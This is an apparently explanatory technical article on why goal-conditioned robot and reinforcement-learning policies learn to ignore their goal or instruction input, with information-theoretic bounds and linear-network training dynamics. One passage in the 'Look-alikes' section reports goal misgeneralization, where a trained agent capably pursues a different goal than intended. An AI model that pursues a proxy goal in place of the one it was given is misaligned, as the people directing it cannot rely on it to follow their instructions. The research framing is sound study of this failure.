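# Why goal-conditioned policies learn to ignore their goal input

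## What it means for a policy to ignore its goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state of the world (or an observation of it, such as a camera image) and a goal. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Most such policies today are neural networks. The goal input is meant to let a person or a planning program direct one trained network to do different things, such as turn left or right, or fetch the milk or the soup. In practice, training often produces a network that acts almost the same way whatever goal it receives. Several other failures, and some good behavior, look the same to someone watching the policy act.

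### How a policy receives a goal and learns from it

Goals come in many forms. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, gave a driving network commands from a short fixed list, such as "turn right at the next intersection". *Rearrangement* (2020) proposes a test in which a robot must bring its surroundings into a specified arrangement. The goal can be given as images of the desired end state, videos, written descriptions or sets of logical conditions. Images and sentences often leave part of the goal unspecified. For example, an object outside the frame of a goal image could end up in several places and still match it. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a network pretrained on images and text, the goal is a written instruction.

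These forms share a structure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats each goal as a yes-or-no test on states, a function f_g that equals 1 where the state satisfies the goal and 0 elsewhere. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes a goal as g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code given to the policy and R_g is a function that measures progress toward the goal. When a user changes the goal, R_g changes by definition, so a different outcome counts as success, but whether the new z_g affects the action depends on what the network has learned.

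The simplest way to train such a policy is behavior cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues collect triples of an observation o_i, a command c_i and an expert's action a_i, and choose the network's parameters θ to minimize

Σ_i ℓ(F(o_i, c_i; θ), a_i),

where F is the network and ℓ penalizes the gap between the predicted and the recorded action. They added the command because the camera image at an intersection does not determine which way the driver will go. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes the same recipe for robot arms, with a target state in the place of the command. The loss scores only the predicted action. A network that predicts well without c_i pays no penalty for leaving it out, and Codevilla and colleagues remark that when the command is just one more input, nothing forces the network to take it into account.

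Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of demonstrations. Each episode starts with a sampled goal, and the reward depends on whether the state the policy reaches meets that goal. Training maximizes the expected total reward averaged over goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the policy a reward of −1 on every step at which the goal remains unmet. An untrained policy almost never reaches its goal and so learns almost nothing, which led them to hindsight relabeling. This method labels a recorded action with a state that the same trajectory reached later, as if that state had been the goal. For example, a hockey shot that misses to the right of the net becomes an example of how to hit a net placed further right. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses the term *achieved outcome* for the state that the trajectory actually produced, and *relabeled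 goal* for an achieved state that replaces the original goal. Relabeling can supply goals for any recorded behavior, but Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that supplying a goal does not ensure that the policy follows it.

People direct a goal-conditioned policy after training by changing its stated goal. If that input has no influence, the policy pursues a goal fixed in its weights, whatever the instruction. Ordinary success rates can fail to reveal this at all. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that each complete at least 98% of a set of simulated tasks. When they changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach, but left the scene unchanged, the policies went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and the newly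 named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. On physical robots, two of these policies picked up the object that the instruction did not name in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials.

### Causally idle goals

A goal input is causally idle at a state s if changing the goal, with the observation held fixed, does not change the policy's action. Formally, π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g′) for every action a and every pair of goals g and g′ that make sense in s. If the policy is stochastic, the action probabilities must stay the same, so an experimenter has to compare many sampled actions.

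To test whether a policy ignores its goal, it is essential to hold the observation fixed. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the side of the pill, while agent B trained on every combination. Both found the pill about 99% of the time in matched mazes, so observing them there would not have revealed a difference. But when the experimenters set the pill's position independently of the floor, agent A went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.536, close to chance, while agent B did so with probability 0.996. The pill is part of what these agents see, so the experimenters had to alter the scene. A separate goal input allows a cleaner experiment, because one can change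 g and leave everything else alone.

Ignoring the goal completely is the extreme case, and researchers have several ways to measure how much a policy uses its goal. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) compares the policy with its average over goals, π₀(a | s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a | s, g), which weights each goal by how often it occurs. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence at a state is zero for every goal exactly when the goal doesn't affect the policy at that state. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Ghosh, Gupta and Levine, 2018) instead compares the policy's action distributions under two goals, summing the KL divergence in both directions and averaging over states.

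A trained network's output rarely stays exactly the same when its goal input changes, and a small change in motor commands may mean little. In the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, the intermediate action predictions shifted when the instruction named a new object, but the arm still went for the old one. When a goal names an object, what matters is which object the arm goes for, and by that standard the instruction had almost no effect. By contrast, a policy in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers a simulated vehicle through a U-shaped maze using a learned direction toward the goal. It succeeded in 45.8% of trials with the correct direction and in 0.2% with the direction reversed. A policy can therefore be mediocre at its task and still depend heavily on its goal input.

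A goal can also be idle at some states and not at others. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced the name of the target object in the instructions to GR00T N1.5, a VLA, and counted how often it still completed the original task. It did so in 50.0% of trials on one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and in 0.0% on another. The 0.0% result shows that the instruction matters on those tasks, but not that the arm obeyed the new one. Idleness over the training states is therefore a weaker condition than idleness everywhere, which requires that the goal never affect the action at any state. Even at a familiar state, changing the goal can produce an input that was not in the training data. If each training scene came with a single goal, the training loss did not directly constrain what the network should do in that scene with a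 different goal.

Idleness is a property of the trained network, whereas redundancy is a property of the data. A goal is redundant if, once the state is known, it provides no further information about the demonstrated action, so that the action-goal information is zero. A network can fail to use an informative goal, and a network trained on redundant goals can still respond when the goal is swapped, because training gives it no incentive to use the goal but doesn't prevent it from doing so. An idle goal can also still be represented inside the network. Grant and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the late layers of five VLAs and recovered the category of the prompt with over 99% accuracy, even where changing the prompt made little difference to behavior.

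### Look-alikes

A robot that fetches the wrong object may have used its instruction but misread it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a study of failures in two VLAs, describes a row of identical bowls on a table. Asked for "the middle bowl", the policy takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. A policy that ignored its instruction could make the same mistake if it always took that bowl. Only another instruction in the same scene can tell these explanations apart, since a policy that misreads "middle" should still reach for a different bowl when asked for "the left bowl".

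Weakness is easier to detect if the experimenter records both what the robot attempted and whether it finished. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and separately counted how often the gripper touched the named object and how often the robot completed the task. On one group of tasks, a model called π₀ touched the right object in 70.9% of trials but finished in only 34.4%, so much of its failure came from execution. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, touched the named object in 6.8% of trials and the object from the original training task in 84.7%. Its 1.1% success rate is a poor measure of its skill, since the arm was mostly carrying out the old task. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) also counts trials in which the robot grasps any object, which shows whether it can grasp even when it chooses the wrong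 one.

A policy that acts the same way for every goal at a state is at fault only if at least two of the available goals require different actions there. In the T-maze that Goyal and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent starts at the foot of the T and its goal lies at one end of the crossbar. The agent should move forward all the way up the stem whichever end holds the goal, and the goal makes a difference only at the junction. Ghosh and colleagues draw a map of three houses, A, B and C. A and B are close together, but the road to B is also the road to C, while A needs a different one. A driver who takes the same road for B and C is not ignoring the destination.

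Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is the hardest case to distinguish from ignoring the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, generally leaving the coin behind. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. CoinRun has no goal input, so the agent can't be tested by swapping goals.

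A policy with a goal input can ignore its goal, competently pursue the wrong one, or both. The robots that kept reaching for the old object did both. But a policy can also respond to its goal and still pursue the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials). If a policy had learned to treat the instruction "yellow line" as "anything yellow", a request for a red line would redirect it, though it might go to a red gem. A policy that ignores its goal may also fail to pursue anything competently. Codevilla and colleagues cite an early driving network that took no command and whose chosen direction often oscillated at a fork in the road.

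### Where the definition is hard to apply

When a robot arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target position, moving the target should not affect the policy until the arm has grasped the cube, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Ignoring the goal is therefore correct during the reach but would be a failure a few seconds later, when the arm is holding the cube. Whether the goal matters during the reach depends on details of the task. In the pick-and-place task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the gripper cannot rotate, so there is little reason to grasp the cube differently for different targets. A robot that could turn its wrist might benefit from choosing its grip based on the target.

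In a pushing task, the goal matters before contact, because the arm has to approach a puck from the south to push it north. In the puck-pushing test of *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reversing the direction input cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the arm still touched the puck frequently. An experimenter who recorded only whether the arm reached the puck might have wrongly concluded that the goal made no difference.

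The choice of substitute goal also matters. Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, not to do the task at hand, and it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. The policy may have ignored the instruction or failed to process the word "not", and a single swap cannot settle which. Nonsense can instead make a policy seem to follow its goal when it does not. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success of π₀.₅ on the set of tasks in which it had kept to the old object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The drop shows that the words affect the action somehow, but an unrelated sentence gives the policy no other task, so it cannot show whether the policy would switch to one. The definition therefore restricts the swap to goals that someone could sensibly set in the scene.

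### A junction with colored walls

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor to a junction. Its goal is "left" or "right", each equally common in the demonstrations, and the demonstrator always turns as the goal directs. The walls at the junction are red or blue. In a fraction c of the demonstrations, the color agrees with the goal (red with "left", blue with "right"), and in the rest the pairing is reversed. This setup combines the T-maze of Goyal and colleagues with the correlated floor of Déletang and colleagues, except that here the goal is a separate input.

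Two simple policies can run this robot. One turns the way the goal directs, and the other turns left at red walls and right at blue ones. They behave identically in every demonstration where color and goal agree, so when c is high, few demonstrations distinguish them. They differ only in conflict cases, which are pairs of state and goal in which the goal calls for a different action than past data suggests for that state. Here, those are a red wall with the goal "right" and a blue wall with the goal "left". Under the policy that follows color, the goal input has no effect on which way the robot turns at the junction. If the wall stays red and the goal changes from "left" to "right", the robot still turns left.

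## When the goal adds no information about the action

The simplest reason for a policy to ignore its goal is that it can reproduce the demonstrations without it. If every red wall in the junction example comes with the goal "left" and every blue wall with "right", a network that uses only the wall color can reproduce every recorded turn. The conditional mutual information between goal and action, given the observation, measures how much the goal adds to predicting the action. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, it is also the most that reading the goal can lower the best achievable loss.

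### The gain from reading the goal

The entropy of an action, H(A) = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a), measures how uncertain the action is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one action is certain, and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats when two actions are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the state. H(A|S,G) is what remains for someone who knows both the state and the goal. The difference is the action-goal information, which information theorists call conditional mutual information:

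I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G).

It is never negative, because knowing the goal cannot on average make the action harder to predict.

Many cloned policies train on the log loss, −ln π(a | s, g), where a is the recorded action. A policy that gave that action probability 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gave it probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. Consider a goal-blind policy q(a | s), and let p(a | s) be how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, whatever their goal. The average loss of q splits into two parts:

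average loss of q = H(A|S) + average over states of KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s)).

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), a paper on explaining the decisions of text classifiers, splits log loss into the conditional entropy and the KL divergence between the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q. The KL divergence is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible log loss equals the conditional entropy. The best goal-blind policy therefore copies the demonstrators' average behavior in each state, and its loss is H(A|S). By the same reasoning, the best policy that reads the goal has a loss of H(A|S,G). Reading the goal thus lowers the minimum loss by I(A;G|S), the information the goal gives about the action once the state is known.

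The result holds for any input to an ideal predictor. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves it for problems such as medical diagnosis, where each further test takes time or money and a doctor wants to know which is worth ordering. One more test result is expected to reduce log loss by the conditional mutual information between that result and the diagnosis, given the results already known. In a goal-conditioned policy, the goal corresponds to the extra test result, the state to the results already known, and the action to the diagnosis.

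With other losses, the gain has a different size and can be zero. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) defines a generalized mutual information for any loss as the fall in average loss that comes from observing a variable. For squared error, Gadgil and colleagues show that this fall equals the reduction in the variance of the target. A goal can therefore carry information about the action without reducing the loss. Suppose that demonstrators steer straight under one goal and swerve left or right equally often under another. The average steering angle is zero in both cases, so a network that outputs a single angle and trains on squared error gains nothing from the goal, even though the demonstrators behave differently under each one.

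Many recent VLAs use flow matching, in which the network receives a recorded action mixed with random noise and predicts the direction from the noise to the action. This is also a squared error, but it does not have the same blind spot. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, studied image generators and asked at what noise level a feature of the image, such as its class, helps to remove the noise. As the noise falls, the noisy image gains information about the feature at a rate equal to half the gap between the best squared errors without and with the feature. Their result also covers a feature added to others that the network already has. With the action in place of the image, the goal as the new feature and the state as the old one, their formulas give

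I(A;G|S) = ∫₀¹ [t / (1 − t)] ΔL(t) dt,

where t runs from pure noise to the clean action, and ΔL(t) is the gap between the best goal-blind and the best goal-reading flow-matching loss at that noise level. Neither the weight nor the gap is ever negative. The integral is therefore zero only if the goal brings no gain at any noise level. Ordinary training weights the noise levels differently, so the overall gain is no longer I(A;G|S) in nats, but a goal with no information still brings no gain and a goal with some information still brings some.

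### When the information vanishes

Mutual information is symmetric, so for goals from a discrete set, such as sentences or commands, one can also write it from the goal's side:

I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A) ≤ H(G|S).

Given the state, the goal can add at most H(G|S) of information about the action, where H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the state is known. If the state determines the goal, as in the junction where wall color and goal always agree, H(G|S) is zero and the goal adds no information.

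*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to VLAs. Because a recorded trajectory contains many camera frames but only one instruction, and frames from trajectories with different instructions seldom look alike, the paper assumes that H(G|S) is at most some small number ε. The best vision-only policy then has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads the instruction. Whether H(G|S) is small depends on whether similar frames occur with different instructions, not on the number of frames alone. For example, two instructions recorded in one unchanging scene, with a thousand frames each, can leave H(G|S) as high as 0.693 nats.

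The goal also adds no information about the action if the state determines the action, as in the stem of the T-maze, where H(A|S) is zero. The information can be zero even when both H(G|S) and H(A|S) are positive. For example, a demonstrator who will carry a cube to one of several targets may pick it up from the left or the right. If the choice of side is independent of the target, knowing the target doesn't help predict the side. The information can also be zero if someone attaches instructions to the wrong demonstrations within a scene. A dataset with many instructions per scene can therefore still have redundant goals.

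All of these quantities depend on which actions one considers. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) splits an instruction into what to do and how to do it, and requires the "how" part to add information about an action that accomplishes the task, beyond what the observation and the "what" part provide. The training loss, however, depends only on recorded actions. If demonstrators always lifted a mug by its handle, the words "by the handle" add no information about the recorded actions, even though other grips would have worked and a user might well want to choose among them.

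### The junction in numbers

In the junction example, the demonstrator always turns as the goal directs, so H(A|S,G) is zero and the gain from reading the goal is simply H(A|S). A goal-blind policy at a red wall can do no better than to predict "left" with probability c, the share of demonstrations in which color and goal agree. Its average loss is

H(A|S) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

With c = 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on nine visits in ten and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats on the tenth, for an average of 0.325 nats. But most steps in a drive are not at a junction. If the robot turns once every fifty steps and otherwise drives straight ahead, the goal matters at only one step in fifty, so the average gain over all steps is fifty times smaller than the gain at a junction.

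| Share of demonstrations in which color and goal agree (c) | Gain per junction step (nats) | Gain per step of the whole drive (nats) | Steps per 10,000 in which color and goal disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.0139 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.0065 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal alone predicts every turn perfectly in all four rows. Ignoring the state, it gives 0.693 nats of information about the action in each row. The part of that information that the wall does not already provide decreases down the table.

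### Redundant and weakly informative goals

The last two rows describe different problems, though they look similar. With c = 1 the goal is redundant. A policy can reach zero loss by following the color, the goal, or any combination of the two that gives the right answer when they agree. Training contains no cases where the color and the goal conflict, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not add any.

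With c = 0.99, the goal is weakly informative. Because conflict cases do occur, only a policy that reads the goal reaches the minimum loss, and enough data and training should in principle produce one. But the incentive to read the goal is weak because conflict cases are rare. The best goal-blind policy has a loss of 4.605 nats on each conflict case and 0.010 on each ordinary junction, so over four fifths of the possible gain comes from one junction in a hundred. If a drive has one junction in fifty steps, about one in twenty training batches of 256 random steps contains a conflict case.

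A large network may also remove that loss without using the goal. The identity applies to the process that generates the demonstrations, but training uses a finite sample in which hardly any camera image occurs twice. A shadow or a scratch on the wall may therefore be enough to identify the two conflict cases in 10,000 steps, and a network that memorizes them reaches zero training loss. On new images, it will still turn according to the color.

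The identity compares the best possible policies, which can extract anything the state contains, but a real network may not be able to. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message contains full information about the plain text in the ordinary sense, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore define the information in an input relative to a family of predictors, as the amount by which the input reduces the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach. Suppose that the junction marked the correct turn with a pattern too intricate for the network to decode, instead of a color. The state would still determine the goal, and I(A;G|S) would be zero. But the network's best loss without the goal would stay near 0.693, and reading the goal would bring it to zero. A redundant goal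 is therefore useless for lowering the loss only if the network can extract the same information from the state.

### The information-collapse argument

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the bound to explain why VLAs neglect their instructions. They begin with how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in a fixed scene, so the scene nearly determines the instruction, and a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". H(G|S) is then close to zero, and by the bound so is I(A;G|S). They call this information collapse. Next they write the policy with Bayes' rule:

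π(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · p(g | a, s) / p(g | s).

If the scene already determines the instruction, then also knowing the action does not change the instruction's probability. The fraction p(instruction | s, a) / p(instruction | s) therefore equals 1, and the policy equals p(a | s), the goal-blind average. The paper concludes that the trained model ignores its instruction, because the lack of additional information ends up "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between action and instruction beyond what the image captures.

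The argument is sound up to the bound. Lian and colleagues train with flow matching instead of the log loss, but the result of Pan and colleagues covers that case. The step that uses Bayes' rule is weaker because it holds on average but fails in the conflict cases. At the junction with c = 0.99, for example, a robot at a red wall has the goal "right" with probability 0.01. Given that the robot turned right, the probability of that goal is 1, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 100. Demonstrators with that goal turn right with certainty, although p(right | red) is 0.01. Information near zero means that such cases are rare, but it does not measure how strongly the goal governs the action when they occur.

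When c = 1, the swapped goal has probability zero at a red wall, so the formula divides zero by zero. The equation π(a | s, g) = p(a | s) then holds only for scene-instruction pairs that occur in the data. Whether the goal input has any causal effect on the action depends on what the policy does with the other pairs.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, approach the same quantity from below. Their method adds synthetic instructions and actions to recorded robot trajectories. To justify it, they label each short stretch of action with a simple command such as "turn left" or "go forward", which they call an atomic command and compute from the action itself. Processing a variable cannot create information, so the atomic command L′ carries no more information about the instruction than the action does. This gives their lemma:

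I(A;G|S) ≥ H(L′|S) − H(L′|G,S).

The right-hand side is large if many different atomic commands occur at the same observation and each is easy to predict from the full instruction. The second condition excludes datasets with many instructions whose wording is unrelated to the action. In the junction, the atomic command is the turn itself and the lemma holds with equality. Adding a synthetic turn the other way for every recorded turn, with the opposite goal and the same wall, would change c to 0.5 and raise the gain per junction step to 0.693 nats, whatever it was before.

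The lemma is about data, and Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a connection to trained policies. They suppose that increasing the information labels give about the action improves instruction following, and call this a simple conceptual model. They state the reverse claim inconsistently, writing in one passage that if the labels are not needed to predict the action, "then the model will ignore them", and in another that the model "may ignore the instruction and still achieve high training accuracy". Only the second, weaker claim follows from the mathematics.

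### Why neglect needs a further premise

A network can depend on an input even when that input adds no information to the others. In the junction with c = 1, the goal and the wall color each add nothing once the other is known. The network can reduce its loss from 0.693 nats to zero by using either one, but if it ignored both because each is redundant, it could only guess which way to turn.

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of two signals, one for the color and one for the goal, each +1 for left and −1 for right, and turns according to the sign of the sum. If both weights start at zero and c = 1, gradient descent increases them at the same rate, because the two signals are identical in every training example. The trained model depends on the goal exactly as much as on the color, even though I(A;G|S) is zero. When the two signals conflict, they cancel and the model has no preference.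 If the color signal is instead three times as strong, its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies a signal three times as large, so color has nine times the influence of the goal and decides every conflict case. I(A;G|S) is zero in both versions, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from the scale of the inputs and how training changes the weights.

Researchers have deliberately created the same situation for image classifiers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes training sets in which several cues, such as color and shape, predict the label equally well, so any remaining preference must come from something other than the strength of the correlation. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that when a simple visual pattern and a more abstract symbol both gave the right answer, the network relied on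 the pattern, possibly because it could learn that solution in fewer passes through the data. When the experimenters made some of the patterns misleading, so that the symbols added information, the network also used the symbols.

Explaining neglect therefore requires an assumption about which solution training reaches. In their 2025 paper on VLAs, Xu and colleagues briefly argue that the model learns the vision-only policy because it is simpler, having one less input. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, explicitly states that gradient descent favors the vision-only solution when the action expert, the part of the network that produces motor commands, starts from random weights.

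Simplicity in this sense explains little at the junction, where a policy that reads one word and skips the image also leaves out an input. It is a stronger argument for a robot arm, which must see the cup to grasp it, so only the instruction is optional. Even then, using fewer inputs is a property of the finished policy, and whether gradient descent finds that policy first depends on the learning dynamics. Some training methods push the other way, and Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce leaves policies relying too much on the instruction.

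Both papers propose training on images and actions first and adding the instruction afterwards. Under their argument, once the network has learned what vision can predict, the only loss left to remove is the part the instruction explains, so the gradient will push the network to use it. By their own bound, that part is at most ε. If the goal is weakly informative, the procedure may isolate an incentive that larger ones would otherwise obscure. If the goal is redundant, there is no loss left to remove, and the argument gives no reason to expect the second stage to teach the network anything about language.

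### World models that ignore actions

The loss identity also applies to inputs other than goals, such as the action given to a world model. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a planning program uses it to compare actions before taking one. If the training data come from an expert whose action depends only on the state, the action adds no information for predicting the next state.

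*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains this for an expert who always takes action π_E(s) in state s. A model that ignores its action input and predicts whatever follows from the expert's action makes no error on the training data. Trained on the junction with c = 1, such a model could predict at a red wall that the robot will end up in the left corridor, even when the action input is a right turn. The next view shows which way the robot turned, so the gain from using the action at a junction is again 0.693, 0.325, 0.056 and 0 nats.

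To test whether trained models behave like this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They did this in four simulated environments, including Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In each, the predictions changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behavior. In Push-T, for example, the expert nearly always moves toward the block before pushing it.

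The finding is a correlation. Actions may have smaller real effects in some of those regions, for instance where an obstacle stops the agent, and Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity does not imply a wrong prediction. The models still responded to the action, though less strongly.

Their planning tests show that narrow data doesn't always produce a model that ignores the action. They trained models on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block, and then tested them on moving the agent to a corner of the workspace without touching the block. Models that learned from camera images planned worse on the new task, while models that received the true positions of the agent and the block planned as well as before or better. Both kinds of model got worse on tasks that required new kinds of contact with the object. Whether a model could use the action in new situations thus depended on how it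 received the state and what the new task required.

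## Why training picks up the observation before the goal

The data alone cannot explain why policies neglect the goal, so the explanation must also cover which input gradient descent uses first. Mathematical work on linear networks with two inputs shows that training first fits the input that covaries most strongly with the target, which removes much of the error from which the network could have learned the other input. Applying this result to robot policies is an inference with some experimental support.

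### A network with two branches

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, analyze a network that predicts a number y from two inputs, x_A and x_B. Their theory covers any two inputs. Here A stands for the observation, B for the goal and y for the action. In the simplest version, each input passes through two layers of weights, U and then V, and the network adds the results:

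ŷ = V_A U_A x_A + V_B U_B x_B.

Engineers call this late fusion, because the network combines the inputs only at the output. The products W_A = V_A U_A and W_B = V_B U_B are the total weights on the observation and the goal. The network has no nonlinearity, so after training it does no more than linear regression, but its weights change in a more complicated way during training.

Suppose that every variable has mean zero. Let Σ_yxA be the covariance of the action with the observation, Σ_yxB its covariance with the goal, Σ_A and Σ_B the covariances of each input with itself, and Σ_AB the covariance between the inputs. Training on squared error with a small learning rate changes the goal branch according to

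τ dU_B/dt = V_Bᵀ e_B and τ dV_B/dt = e_B U_Bᵀ, with e_B = Σ_yxB − W_A Σ_AB − W_B Σ_B,

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The quantity e_B is the covariance between the goal and the network's remaining error, y − ŷ. It contains the term W_A Σ_AB, so as the observation branch learns, it takes away from e_B whatever part of the goal's link to the action the observation can account for. The equations also multiply the change in each layer by the size of the other layer. A branch with tiny weights therefore grows slowly, and a branch at exactly zero does not grow at all.

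These equations have a fixed point at which the network has learned to use only the observation. At this point, W_A = Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹, the ordinary regression of the action on the observation alone, and W_B = 0. The point is a saddle, where the gradient of the loss is zero but some small changes to the goal branch's weights would lower the loss. A network that starts with small random weights comes close to the saddle and stays near it for a while. During this period, called the unimodal phase, the training loss stops falling and the network acts on the observation alone.

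### How long the goal waits

While all the weights are small, the two branches barely affect each other, and each grows exponentially. The observation branch grows at a rate proportional to ‖Σ_yxA‖, the magnitude of its covariance with the action, and the goal branch at a rate proportional to ‖Σ_yxB‖. If the first is larger, the observation branch reaches full size at a time t_A when the goal branch is still tiny. After t_A, the growth rate of the goal branch changes to ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖, because the observation branch has now fitted everything it can. Zhang and colleagues add the time before t_A to the time the goal branch still needs and obtain

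t_B/t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yxA‖ − ‖Σ_yxB‖) / ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖,

where t_B is the time at which the network learns the goal. The numerator measures the head start of the observation, and the denominator measures what is left for the goal to explain. The size of the initial weights cancels out, provided that it is small. The formula is an approximation, but it closely matched simulations of linear networks and of two-layer networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinearity, that learned a linear task.

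Suppose the action is the sum of the observation x_A and the goal x_B, so y = x_A + x_B. The observation has a standard deviation of 2, the goal has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Then Σ_yxA = 4 + 2ρ and Σ_yxB = 1 + 2ρ, so the numerator is 3 for any ρ. The denominator is 1 − ρ², so the ratio is 1 + 3/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Growth rate of the observation branch | Growth rate of the goal branch before t_A | Growth rate of the goal branch after t_A | t_B/t_A |
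|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| 0.99 | 5.98 | 2.98 | 0.0199 | about 152 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | infinite |

When the observation and goal have a correlation ρ of 0.9, the goal branch at first grows at a rate of 2.8, compared with 1 when they are uncorrelated. Once the network has learned the observation, the rate drops to 1 − ρ² = 0.19, about a fifteenth of what it was. In this example, 1 − ρ² is also the variance of the action that the observation leaves unexplained, so reading the goal can reduce the squared error by at most that much. A goal that adds little information beyond the observation therefore reduces the error only slightly and takes a long time to learn. At a correlation of 1, the goal is redundant and the network never learns to use it.

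### Speed and usefulness

During the unimodal phase, the observation branch also learns effects that are due to the goal. In the example, the correct weight on the observation is 1, but the regression on the observation alone gives 1 + ρ/2, or 1.45 at a correlation of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this misattribution. It increases the error in conflict cases. If the observation is one standard deviation above its mean and the goal one below, the correct action is 2 − 1 = 1, but the network outputs 2.9. Once the goal branch grows, training brings the weight on the observation back down to 1. With a negative correlation, the weight starts out too low instead.

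A network can learn a less useful input first, which Zhang and colleagues call a superficial preference. This happens because the order of learning depends on an input's covariance with the action, which increases with the input's numerical scale, while the amount by which the input can lower the loss does not depend on its scale. For example, if the target is y = 0.2 x_A + x_B and the inputs are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 for x_A and 1 for x_B, the A branch grows at a rate of 1.8 and the B branch at a rate of 1. Yet x_A contributes only 0.36 to the target's variance, while x_B contributes 1.

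The junction with colored walls is a more extreme case because the goal alone determines the turn there. Let the turn and the goal each be +1 for left and −1 for right, and let the color signal be +3 for red and −3 for blue. If color and goal agree in a fraction c of the demonstrations, their correlation is ρ = 2c − 1, and the formula gives a ratio of learning times of 1 + (3ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ²). The network therefore takes 4.9 times as long to learn the goal as the color when c = 0.9, and 50 times as long when c = 0.99.

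If the color signal were the same size as the goal signal, the goal branch would grow faster for any c below 1, and the network would learn the goal first. The theory is symmetric between its inputs, so it predicts that a policy will neglect the goal only if the observation covaries more strongly with the action, with both inputs measured at the scale the network receives.

### From a delay to permanent neglect

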